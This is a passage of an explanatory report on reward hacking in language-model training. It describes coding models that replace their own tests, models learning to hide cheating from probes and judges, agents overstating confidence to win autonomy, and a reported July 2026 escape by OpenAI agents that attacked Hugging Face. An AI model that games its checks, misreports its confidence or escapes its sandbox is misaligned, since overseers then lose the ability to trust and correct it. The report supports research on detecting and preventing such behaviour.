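The penalties may also lower the scores of good answers. One applies when a reply spends three or more sentences restating the patient's words before asking a question. Restating is an ordinary counselling technique, and the psychologists may have preferred some of those replies for good reasons, but the penalty from a general-purpose language model overrides their preference.

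### Retraining the reward model

Dynalize produces a list of exploited habits and thousands of answers that show them, which a developer could use to repair the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling by pairing high-scoring replies that triggered no penalty with replies to the same conversation that triggered at least one. They added the roughly 15,000 resulting comparisons to the original 30,000 or so, then trained a new reward model.

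When they trained a policy on the new reward model alone, the policy's MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. A Dynalize run with the new reward model found 15 penalties, most of them new. One was for abrupt replies such as "Night." and "Talk soon.", the opposite of the long-winded habits in the first list. Stacked questions and needless restatement appeared again despite the new training data.

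Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The original reward model predicted 78.48% of test comparisons correctly and the new one 78.61%, but those comparisons did not come from a policy trained for 200 steps to maximise the score. The result shows that fixing a list of known habits does not necessarily make the score safe to maximise, although further rounds of retraining might still succeed.

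In a separate test, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each one with the earlier replies as context. Even with this extra context, the benchmark score still rose and then fell when no penalties were applied.

### Subtracting the exploited part of the reward

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the reward after training has finished, assuming access to the trained model and the starting model but not to the original reward model. If training has made an answer 20 times as probable, its reward was presumably high. The reconstructed reward is the logarithm of that ratio, here about 3, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the request. In practice, they train a small network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers by the starting model, and use the network's score as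 the reconstructed reward.

They then split this score into a sum of contributions from many internal features. To find the ones responsible for hacking, they need about 100 to 500 answers already labelled as hacked. They flag a feature if it raises the reward on those answers and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. The flagged features make up the hacking part, R_hack, and the others the clean part, R_clean. The corrected reward is

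R_clean − ηR_hack,

where η sets the size of the penalty.

Unlike PAR, this can change which answer ranks first. Suppose a padded answer gets 3 from clean features and 2 from padding, while a concise answer gets 3.5 from clean features alone. The padded answer ranks first on the original score, with 5 against 3.5. Leaving out the hacking part puts the concise answer first, with 3.5 against 3. Subtracting the hacking part with η = 1 widens the gap to 3.5 against 1. Subtraction can also overcorrect, because the padded answer, with a clean score of 3, would rank below a concise one with a clean score of only 2.

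In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones. Beigi and colleagues then compared their corrections with standard methods. The gap in the table is the learned score minus a second score used as a stand-in for true quality, so a smaller gap means less hacking. The other columns come from a separate test of over-cautious models.

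| Method | Gap | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1.86 | 23.4 | 89.8 |
| Clipped reward | 1.48 | 19.5 | 89.2 |
| KL penalty | 1.42 | 18.2 | 88.2 |
| Hacking part left out | 0.62 | 10.8 | 90.8 |
| Hacking part subtracted | 0.41 | 8.2 | 91.2 |

The comparison favours the corrections because only they had labelled examples of the kind of hacking the test measured. The corrected reward is also a learned score. A penalty kept the policy close to the already trained model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with longer training.

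### What someone has to recognise first

PAR needs only a reference answer, because it doesn't distinguish a trick from an improvement. The other two methods can reverse the order of answers, but only for flaws that a person or model has already recognised. Beigi and colleagues' method needs people who know what hacking looks like in the task and can label examples of it. Dynalize needs no examples in advance, but a habit has to appear in several of the sampled answers, GLM 5.2 has to identify it as a flaw, and the smaller judge then has to detect it in single answers. The next case covers coding models, where it matters more how large a penalty should be when detection often fails.

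A false statement that sounds convincing may pass all of these checks. Wen and colleagues, whom Fu and colleagues cite, found that RLHF can make incorrect answers more persuasive. A proposer that cannot tell an answer is wrong cannot describe what is wrong with it, and people who believe the answer will not label it as hacked.

Miao and colleagues try to discourage reward hacking without having to describe the flaw being exploited. They train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, then measure how far each new answer lies from the starting model's answers in the reward model's internal representation. The distance accounts for how much the starting model's answers normally vary, and training penalises large distances. Developers can also monitor for hacking by counting answers at distances that fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers should reach.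 However, a good answer might also lie that far away if the starting model never wrote anything like it. Miao and colleagues report that hacked answers stood out across four models and 15 datasets while normal ones did not, but they used GPT-4 to decide which answers were hacked, so the result covers only hacking that GPT-4 could recognise.

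## Coding models that rewrote the tests, and penalties for being caught

A program can check code more reliably than a learned score can rate a story, because it can run the code on examples with known answers. Developers therefore often reward coding models for passing such tests. But a model that can change the tests can earn full marks without solving the problem.

### A test that the model could replace

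Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a setting where a model learned to replace its tests without any encouragement. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 992 medium or hard programming problems. In each prompt, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but not that defining a function with the same name in its answer would replace the real tests.

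Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3, even if the model had written the tests itself. A successful cheat therefore earned 3.5, the same as an honest solution. Some of the replacement tests checked nothing, and others printed the results without comparing them with the right answers. *SimHack* (2026) uses the same reward and adds a second loophole, in which a solution only has to pass the examples printed in the problem.

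Wong and colleagues counted an answer as reward hacking if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. A correct solution that also replaced the tests did not count, which mattered when they discarded hacked answers.

Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in about 0.09% of its answers. In the first experiments, from December 2025, the model learned to cheat within about 100 training steps in every run without a countermeasure, and the trained models cheated on 79% of test problems. In the 2026 study, the model learned to cheat in all ten runs without a countermeasure.

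### Penalties, discarding and three kinds of detector

The researchers compared two ways of using a detector. One subtracts a penalty from the reward of each flagged answer, by default the 3 points that passing the tests would earn. The other, which they call screening, discards flagged answers so that the model does not learn from them. The 2025 experiments had three runs per setting:

- With a perfect detector, which knew the real test results, the trained models cheated about 0% of the time with penalties and 0.9% with discarding. Both solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole.
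- When the researchers made the perfect detector wrong 10% of the time at random, one of the three runs with penalties learned to cheat.
- A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was about 80% accurate during training. No run with penalties learned to cheat, but one with discarding did.
- A judge, another language model that read the answers, was only about 50% accurate during training, though it flagged most of the cheats. Penalties still gave some protection, but two of the three runs with discarding learned to cheat.

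They also tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to exploit the task during training and removes it afterwards. The aim is for the model to associate cheating with the instruction and behave normally without it. This gave modest protection that varied widely between runs.

The 2026 results were less encouraging. Most runs with penalties from a new probe or a new judge still learned to cheat. The new probe was trained on general examples of deception and similar behaviour, whereas the 2025 probe was trained on cheats from this setting. Penalties from a probe trained on cheats from this setting again suppressed cheating, so having examples of the cheat in advance helps a great deal.

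A detector's high accuracy before training did not guarantee success. Artificial detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made random errors did as well as or better than real detectors of similar or higher accuracy. Training against a detector can teach a model to conceal its cheating, so the detection rate may fall during training.

### The penalty that makes cheating unprofitable

Suppose successful cheating earns g, the detector catches a cheat with probability p, and a caught agent loses g and pays a penalty F on top. The average return from cheating is

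(1 − p)g − pF.

If honest work would earn nothing, as on a task that cannot be solved honestly, cheating has no expected gain when the penalty F is at least g(1 − p)/p. At p = 0.2, F must be at least 4g, because on average four of every five cheats earn g each and the penalty on the fifth must cancel those gains. At p = 0.05, F must be at least 19g.

Detectors often do better than this on known kinds of cheating. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, caught 81.7% of hacking episodes in a collection of games, simulated robots and other small tasks. At that rate, a penalty of about 0.22g is enough. But more than a fifth of the episodes their detectors flagged were not hacking.

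Such false alarms mean that large penalties also hurt honest agents. If the detector flags 2% of honest answers, a penalty of 19g makes an honest agent lose an average of 0.38g per answer. An agent that solves 35% of its problems earns only 0.35g per answer before penalties, so it would do better to submit nothing. A penalty of 4g would take away only 0.08g per answer.

Wong and colleagues use a single deduction D, which they subtract from whatever the answer earned. Cheating then returns g − pD on average. Honest work returns sg − fD, where s is the chance of solving the problem and f is the false-alarm rate. Cheating is unprofitable compared with honest work when

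D ≥ g(1 − s)/(p − f).

The deduction can be smaller when honest work succeeds more often, because the agent has more to lose by cheating. It must be larger when there are more false alarms, because they reduce the return from honest work. If the detector flags honest answers as often as cheating, no deduction is large enough to deter cheating.

Wong and colleagues work through an example with the artificial detector that is right 90% of the time, a solve rate of 35% and a deduction of 3. Including the 0.5 for compiling, cheating earns 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. The honest attempt earns more even though the detector misses one cheat in ten.

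The table applies the formula to their detectors, again with a solve rate of 35%. The detection and false-alarm rates for the real detectors come from tests on separate coding answers before training. The last column shows the average reward an honest attempt would receive with the deduction in the previous column, excluding the 0.5 for compiling.

| Detector | Cheats caught | Honest answers flagged | Smallest sufficient deduction | Average for an honest attempt |
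|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 5.3g | 0.31g |
| Probe, default threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 1.6g | 0.20g |
| Probe, lenient threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 1.3g | −0.18g |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 67% | 3.5% | 1.02g | 0.31g |
| Artificial, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.8g | 0.27g |
| Artificial, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.6g | −0.14g |

By this formula, the default deduction of 1g is too small for the probe at any threshold and slightly too small for the judge. This fits the finding that most runs with those detectors learned to cheat. Fewer runs cheated when the deduction was raised or the probe's threshold was lowered, but small deductions and strict thresholds did not reduce cheating.

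Where the last column is negative, an agent that never triggers the detector does better by giving up than by trying honestly. Something similar happened when Wong and colleagues made the deduction proportional to the probe's score, so that even mildly suspicious answers lost some reward. With a maximum deduction of 2g, 40% of these runs collapsed. In one collapse they describe in detail, nearly all the flagged answers had been honest. Some collapsed models submitted a program that only printed "Hello, world!", similar to how the maths models trained on step scores had ended up replying "Happy Birthday."

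### Why a larger penalty may change nothing

The formula compares average rewards, but GRPO learns from rewards rescaled by the group's average and standard deviation, as in the DIVER example.

Suppose a fraction q of the answers in a group earn a and the rest earn a smaller amount b. The average is b + q(a − b), and the standard deviation is (a − b)√(q(1 − q)). After normalisation, the better answers have the value

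√((1 − q)/q)

and the worse ones have −√(q/(1 − q)). The gap a − b has cancelled out. If a group contains only two different rewards, the update depends on which answers did better and how many there were, but not on how much better they did.

Wong and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem. Suppose 15 are wrong but compile, earning 0.5 each, and one is a cheat. An uncaught cheat earns 3.5, which normalises to √15, or about 3.87. The normalised value of a caught cheat depends on the deduction. The last two columns average the caught and uncaught cases, assuming no false alarms.

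| Deduction | Reward if caught | Normalised value if caught | Average at 20% detection | Average at 51% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5g | 2.0 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| 1g | 0.5 | 0 | 3.10 | 1.90 |
| 2g | −2.5 | −3.87 | 2.32 | −0.08 |
| 20g | −56.5 | −3.87 | 2.32 | −0.08 |

With a deduction of 0.5g, training reinforces a caught cheat as strongly as an uncaught one, because its reward of 2.0 is still the highest in the group. At 1g, all 16 answers earn the same reward, so the group has no effect on training. Any deduction above 1g makes the caught cheat the lowest-scoring answer, and increasing the deduction further changes nothing.

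In these groups, no deduction is enough at 20% detection, although the formula gives 5g as sufficient when honest work earns nothing. This is because training reinforces the cheat four times for every time it discourages it, and each update has the same strength. While cheats are this rare and honest answers fail, the designer has to catch more than half of the cheats.

The size of the deduction matters again when caught and uncaught cheats appear in the same group, because the group then contains more than two different rewards. Suppose eight of the 16 answers are wrong and eight are cheats, one of them caught. With a deduction of 3g, the cheats have an average normalised value of 0.41, so training favours cheating. With 20g, the average is −0.16, so training discourages cheating, but by that stage the model is already cheating half the time.

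Very large deductions also interfere with learning from honest answers. In a group with five right and 11 wrong answers, the normalised values of right and wrong answers differ by 2.16. If the detector falsely flags one of the wrong answers and the deduction is 20g, the difference between the right answers and the other wrong ones shrinks to 0.20. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, about 28% of groups of 16 honest answers contain at least one false alarm. In those groups, the model learns mainly to avoid answers like the flagged one. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation would avoid this shrinkage, but the flagged answer would then have a much larger effect on the update.

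Normalisation may also help explain why easier problems led to less cheating. An uncaught cheat among 15 wrong answers has a value of 3.87, but if seven of the other 15 answers are right, the value falls to 1. When Wong and colleagues used problems the model could already solve 49% of the time, rather than 20%, only 60% of runs without a detector learned to cheat. They continued these runs for twice as long and found almost no change, so the easier problems had not simply delayed the cheating.

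### Discarding flagged answers

When the program discards a flagged answer, it leaves the answer out of the group's average and standard deviation, and the answer's reward does not affect the update. In the group with one cheat and 15 wrong answers, a caught cheat therefore has a value of 0, and the average value of cheating is (1 − p) × 3.87, which is positive unless the detector catches every cheat. Discarding reduces how often training reinforces cheating but, unlike a large enough penalty, never discourages it.

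In groups of this kind, deducting exactly 1g has the same effect as discarding. The two differ when the group includes an honest success. With seven right answers, eight wrong ones and a caught cheat, the penalty leaves the cheat at 0.5, below the group's average, so training discourages it. Discarding would leave it at 0.

In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues used perfect detection to discard every answer that met their definition of reward hacking, but four of ten runs still learned to cheat. The definition left out correct solutions that also replaced the tests. These received the full reward of 3.5, so training could reinforce the habit of replacing the tests on problems the model could solve. On harder problems, the same habit produced cheats. A penalty would have discouraged the habit whenever the solution was wrong.

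A detector can avoid this gap by flagging attempts to cheat whether or not they work. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained detectors on coding sessions in which Qwen3-8B could often edit both its solution and the test file. Given one attempt and one honest session on the same problem, detectors trained only on successful cheats scored the attempt higher 13–65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on all attempts did so at least 96% of the time. Strong penalties based on the detector during GRPO training cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model kept producing honest, correct solutions.

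False alarms do less damage with discarding than with penalties, because discarding an honest answer only removes one example to learn from. In the 2025 experiments, models trained with discarding solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties from equally accurate detectors. But heavy discarding can leave undetected cheats as most of the remaining answers, as happened in one run where the program was discarding more than half of all answers.

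In a separate medical task, the model could earn half marks by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Wong and colleagues set a probe to flag 75% of such answers, which meant it also flagged 48% of the others. They discarded everything it flagged and used easier questions. The model then agreed with wrong suggestions less often, at about the same rate as a model trained without the half marks, and its accuracy was only 1.2 points lower than with no countermeasure. In a biography-writing task, discarding flagged answers led to slightly more hacking than a penalty did.

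### How to score a model that cheats

Evaluators who measure a model's ability must also decide what to do about detected cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, faced this choice in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

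| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheat as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measure of what the model can do. It also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

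## Paying for honest reports of doubt and of impossible tasks

A model that cannot solve a problem could report this instead of cheating, but most training rewards give no credit for doing so. If a checker gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might earn the point.

### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a right answer scores one point and wrong answers and abstentions score zero, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs. One of the plausible answers must be right, and there are finitely many of them, so at least one has a probability above zero. Giving that answer therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

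The advantage of guessing can be tiny. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so it earns 0.003 points on average, which is still more than zero. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Developers also compare finished models by scores of this kind. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit, but may rate "I don't know" below an answer containing false statements.

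*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% of them correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini would rank higher if each wrong answer lost even a tenth of a point.

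### A price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and scoring each response as follows:

- A right answer earns 1.
- "I don't know" earns 0.
- A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t).

If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), has the same formula as the break-even penalty for cheating, with the chance of being wrong in place of the chance of being caught.

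With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 75% chance of being right then earns 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as abstaining. At 90% it earns 0.6, and at 60% it loses 0.6. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds. The 2026 version gives 3.)

The designer can create the same incentives without negative scores by giving a score of t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer score 1, 0.75 and 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3. GRPO makes identical updates under both versions because it rescales rewards within each group.

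Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best when it is high and a bold model does best when it is low, so no model does best whatever the penalty unless it is always right. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best whatever the penalty by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough.

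Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would change which models developers prefer. They applied a simple method for reducing false answers to four models. Each model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA with and without this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Stated penalty of 1, no check | Stated penalty of 1, with check |
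|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every model's score. Stating the penalty also helped without the check. GPT-5, for example, scored 0.05 when the penalty was applied but not stated, and 0.18 when it was stated. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

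The experiment used these scores only to evaluate models, not to train them. Training on them could teach a model to abstain every time, much as some of the heavily penalised coding models stopped attempting the task and printed "Hello, world!". When t is 0.75, a model that solves 20% of its problems and cannot tell which ones loses 2.2 points per answer on average, so it would do best never to answer. A designer might therefore have to start with a low threshold and raise it as the model improves.

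### Scoring a stated probability

A threshold only sorts answers into those worth giving and those not. At t = 0.75, a model answers whether it is 76% or 99% sure, and the user cannot tell which. The designer could instead ask the model for its probability of being correct and reward it according to how well that probability matches the outcome.

A reward of this kind is a proper scoring rule if stating one's true belief gives the highest expected reward, and strictly proper if every other statement gives less. Some sensible-looking rewards are not proper. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right, and its penalty is the distance between its stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Saying 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Saying 1 gives a penalty of 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong, an average of 0.30, so the model does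 better by exaggerating its confidence.

Squaring the distance removes this incentive. The result is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950. If the true chance is p and the model states q, its expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying out gives p − 2pq + q², which equals

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q. The first is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting the truth gives the smallest expected loss. In the example, the expected loss is now 0.21 for saying 0.7 and still 0.30 for saying 1.

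The proof also shows a problem with using the Brier score as the only reward. A truthful model still loses p(1 − p) on average, which is largest when its answer has an even chance of being right and zero when the answer is certain to be right or wrong. A model can therefore give a deliberately absurd answer to a hard question, state a confidence of 0 and lose nothing, while an honest attempt with a 70% chance of success would lose an average of 0.21.

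### Paying for being right as well

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that earlier methods which trained language models only on scoring rules were open to this trick. Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a right answer:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one given with the same confidence earns −0.81.

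Subtracting the expected Brier loss from p gives the expected reward,

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

Stating q = p is still best, because the added point does not depend on q. A model that does this scores p² on average, which rises with p, so its average score is highest for the answer most likely to be right. An absurd answer given with a confidence of 0 scores 0, while an honest attempt with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average.

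The reward also favours a model that can tell which of its answers are right. Suppose two models each get half their answers right, so 0–1 scoring would reward them equally. The first has a 50% chance of being right on every question and reports this, earning 0.25 on average. The second is certain to be right on half the questions and certain to be wrong on the rest, and earns 0.5 on average by reporting this honestly.

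The RLCR reward can be derived from the threshold scores. Multiplying a threshold score by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. If t is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers only when its stated confidence q is above t, the average score is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives exactly the RLCR reward. This also shows why the model does best by stating its true confidence p. At each threshold it should answer only if p is above t, and stating q = p makes it do so at every threshold.

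If the designer doubled the weight on the squared error, an honest answer would earn 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half, and absurd answers would again earn more on hard questions. Equal weights put as much weight on the squared error as possible without causing this problem.

The designer cannot substitute just any proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score pays log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. It is strictly proper, but its penalties are unbounded. If a right answer also earns one point, an honest model's expected reward is negative whenever its chance of being right is between 0 and about 65%. A larger reward for right answers narrows that range but never closes it. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to other proper scoring rules if the rule is bounded and a right answer earns enough.

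### What the calibration reward did in training

Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. In the first experiment, it trained on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, each of which needs facts from two separate paragraphs. To create uncertainty, the researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third.

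Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence. The last two columns of the table are averages over six other question sets, which the model had not trained on.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy on other sets (%) | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
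| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Right answers only, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers had an accuracy of 63% and a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had always reported 100% confidence. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR removed most of the overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

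A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time and states 62% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero. Its average squared error would be about 0.24. The model trained with RLCR had an average squared error of 0.21, so it learned something about individual questions, but not much. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it assigned higher confidence to the right one 69% of the time.

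The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. The model rewarded only for right answers had a calibration error of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when it was told to write the same analysis. The RLCR model's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when it skipped the analysis, but this was still far below the other model's, and its responses were less than half as long.

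In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). A version that was first trained on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis reached 0.08, but its accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. On unfamiliar material, RLCR models remained overconfident and sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

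The guarantee depends on the checker, because the model does best by stating the probability that the checker will mark its answer as right. A coding model that has replaced its tests can accurately state a 100% chance of passing and collect the full reward. Like potential-based shaping, the calibration term doesn't change which answer is best under the task reward, even when the task reward is wrong.

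### Appeals against impossible tasks

Reporting confidence honestly also does little for an agent whose task has no solution. Under RLCR, an honest attempt at an impossible task earns at most 0, while a cheat that the checker accepts earns 1. An informal proposal from August 2026 would therefore give agents a third option, a right of appeal, but no experiment has tested it.

It was a response to an incident the month before. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on hacking tasks broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents worked together and apparently discussed the attack in fairly plain English, but OpenAI did not notice at the time.

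The appeal proposal attributes much of the cheating to the tasks. According to the proposal, some tasks were impossible because files the agents needed were missing, and cheating was the only way to earn any reward on them because the checker could not detect the problem and the agents had no way to report it.

Under the proposal, an agent could stop at any point and claim that the task is impossible or ambiguous, or that the checker is faulty. Training would handle the claim as follows:

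1. The agent submits evidence that a judge can verify, such as a list of the files actually present, or one precise question whose answer would let it continue. It also states the probability that the appeal will succeed.
2. A cheap judge decides the obvious cases and passes the others to more capable judges, with a human at the end of the chain.
3. If the appeal succeeds, the program resets the episode. If it fails, the ordinary reward stands.
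4. In either case, the program scores the stated probability with the Brier score or another proper scoring rule.

Because these rules could teach agents never to appeal, the proposal adds two checks. At random moments, the program would force an agent that has not appealed to state how likely an appeal is to succeed. Designers would also plant tasks they know are impossible and penalise agents that fail to appeal on them. An agent might learn to recognise the planted tasks and appeal only on those, so the random checks would have to continue.

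### Worthless appeals that score perfectly

The scoring rule gives the agent a reason to state its chances honestly, but no reason to appeal only when it has grounds. If the agent appeals without any grounds and states a 0% chance of success, the judge rejects the appeal and the agent gets a perfect score because its prediction was exactly right.

The harm this does depends on details that the proposal leaves open. The table gives the expected payment for four honest appeals under four possible rules, excluding anything the agent gains from a reset. An agent that does not appeal receives 0 in every case.

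| Chance of success, honestly stated | Minus squared error | 1 minus squared error | Success minus squared error | The same, with a fee of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.91 | 0.01 | −0.24 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

If perfect scores bring a positive reward, as in the second rule, an agent can get 1 point for every worthless appeal and repeat it as often as the program allows, just as the soccer robot kept touching the ball. The first rule gives no reward for worthless appeals, but it penalizes a reasonable appeal with a 60% chance of success more than a pointless one, so agents would report only the faults they were sure of.

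The third rule copies RLCR by adding a point for a successful appeal. Any appeal with some chance of success then has a positive expected reward, so judges could receive many weak ones. A fixed fee removes the incentive to file these. With a fee of 0.25, appealing is worthwhile only when the square of the chance of success exceeds 0.25, which means a chance above 50%. The fee does not depend on the stated probability, so appellants still do best by stating their true estimate.

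Rewarding successful appeals also makes cheating less attractive. A reset alone earns the agent nothing on the impossible task, so cheating has a higher expected return if there is any chance of escaping detection. If a well-founded appeal earns 0.75, an undetected cheat earns 1 and a caught cheat earns 0, the agent does better to appeal when the detector catches more than a quarter of cheats.

This reward creates a new proxy, however. An agent might delete a file and then report it missing, so the judge would have to inspect the task as it was at the start. The agent might also learn to write false appeals that persuade the judge. As with the checker in RLCR, the agent's stated probability would then accurately predict the judge's decision but not whether the task was impossible.

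The random checks also give an agent a reason to understate an appeal's chance of success, because the penalty depends on the probability it states. The proposal would penalise an agent that states a high chance when forced to answer, since it should have appealed already. Suppose the agent loses the squared error plus 0.4 times its stated probability. If it believes the chance is p, it minimises its expected loss by stating p − 0.2, so an agent that believes the chance is 90% does best to say 70%. The designer could avoid this by letting a judge decide whether the task was impossible and basing the penalty only on that decision.

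### When confidence buys permission

The same conflict arises whenever an agent's stated confidence affects something else it is rewarded for. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where an overseer uses the stated confidence to decide whether the agent may act without human approval. For example, a coding agent might have to state its confidence in a change before making it.

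Let q be the stated confidence, p the true chance of success and A(q) the probability that the overseer approves. The agent's payoff is

w_C × S(q, p) + w_A × A(q) × R,

where S is a strictly proper score, R is the task reward for the action, and w_C and w_A are the weights on calibration and autonomy. An agent without approval receives no task reward.

With the Brier score and a fixed approval threshold, an agent below the threshold may gain by exaggerating, because the score squares the exaggeration and so penalises small ones very little. Suppose the overseer approves anything at 80% or more, and R and w_C are both 1. If an agent's true chance is 60% and it claims 80%, its expected squared error rises by only 0.2² = 0.04, so it gains by exaggerating if w_A is above 0.04. Even with w_A at 0.01, every agent with a chance between 70% and 80% would claim 80%.

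Replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual rule does not help. If the probability of approval equals the stated confidence and R is 1, the agent scores best by stating a confidence of p + w_A/(2w_C), capped at 100%. With w_A at 0.2 and w_C at 1, the agent overstates its confidence by ten percentage points, or by less where the cap applies. Lovén and colleagues state that the score stays strictly proper only if the approval rule ignores the stated confidence, and such a rule provides no safeguard.

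From this they derive an impossibility result about three goals: choosing the most useful action (helpfulness), reporting the true chance of success (calibration) and acting without asking a human (autonomy). An agent can fully achieve any two:

- It can choose the best action and report honestly, but it must then ask for permission when its chance is too low.
- It can choose the best action and go ahead alone, but only by exaggerating.
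- It can report honestly and go ahead alone if it chooses safer and less useful actions.

The three cannot all hold if some of the best actions are less likely to succeed than the overseer requires. The result also assumes that the overseer announces the approval rule in advance and keeps to it, that each decision stands alone, that the agent gains from approval, and that the program scores every report against what happened. It takes calibration to mean that the report is exactly right on every task, not just on average. Scoring every report may be hard, because an overseer who blocks an action often never finds out whether it would have worked.

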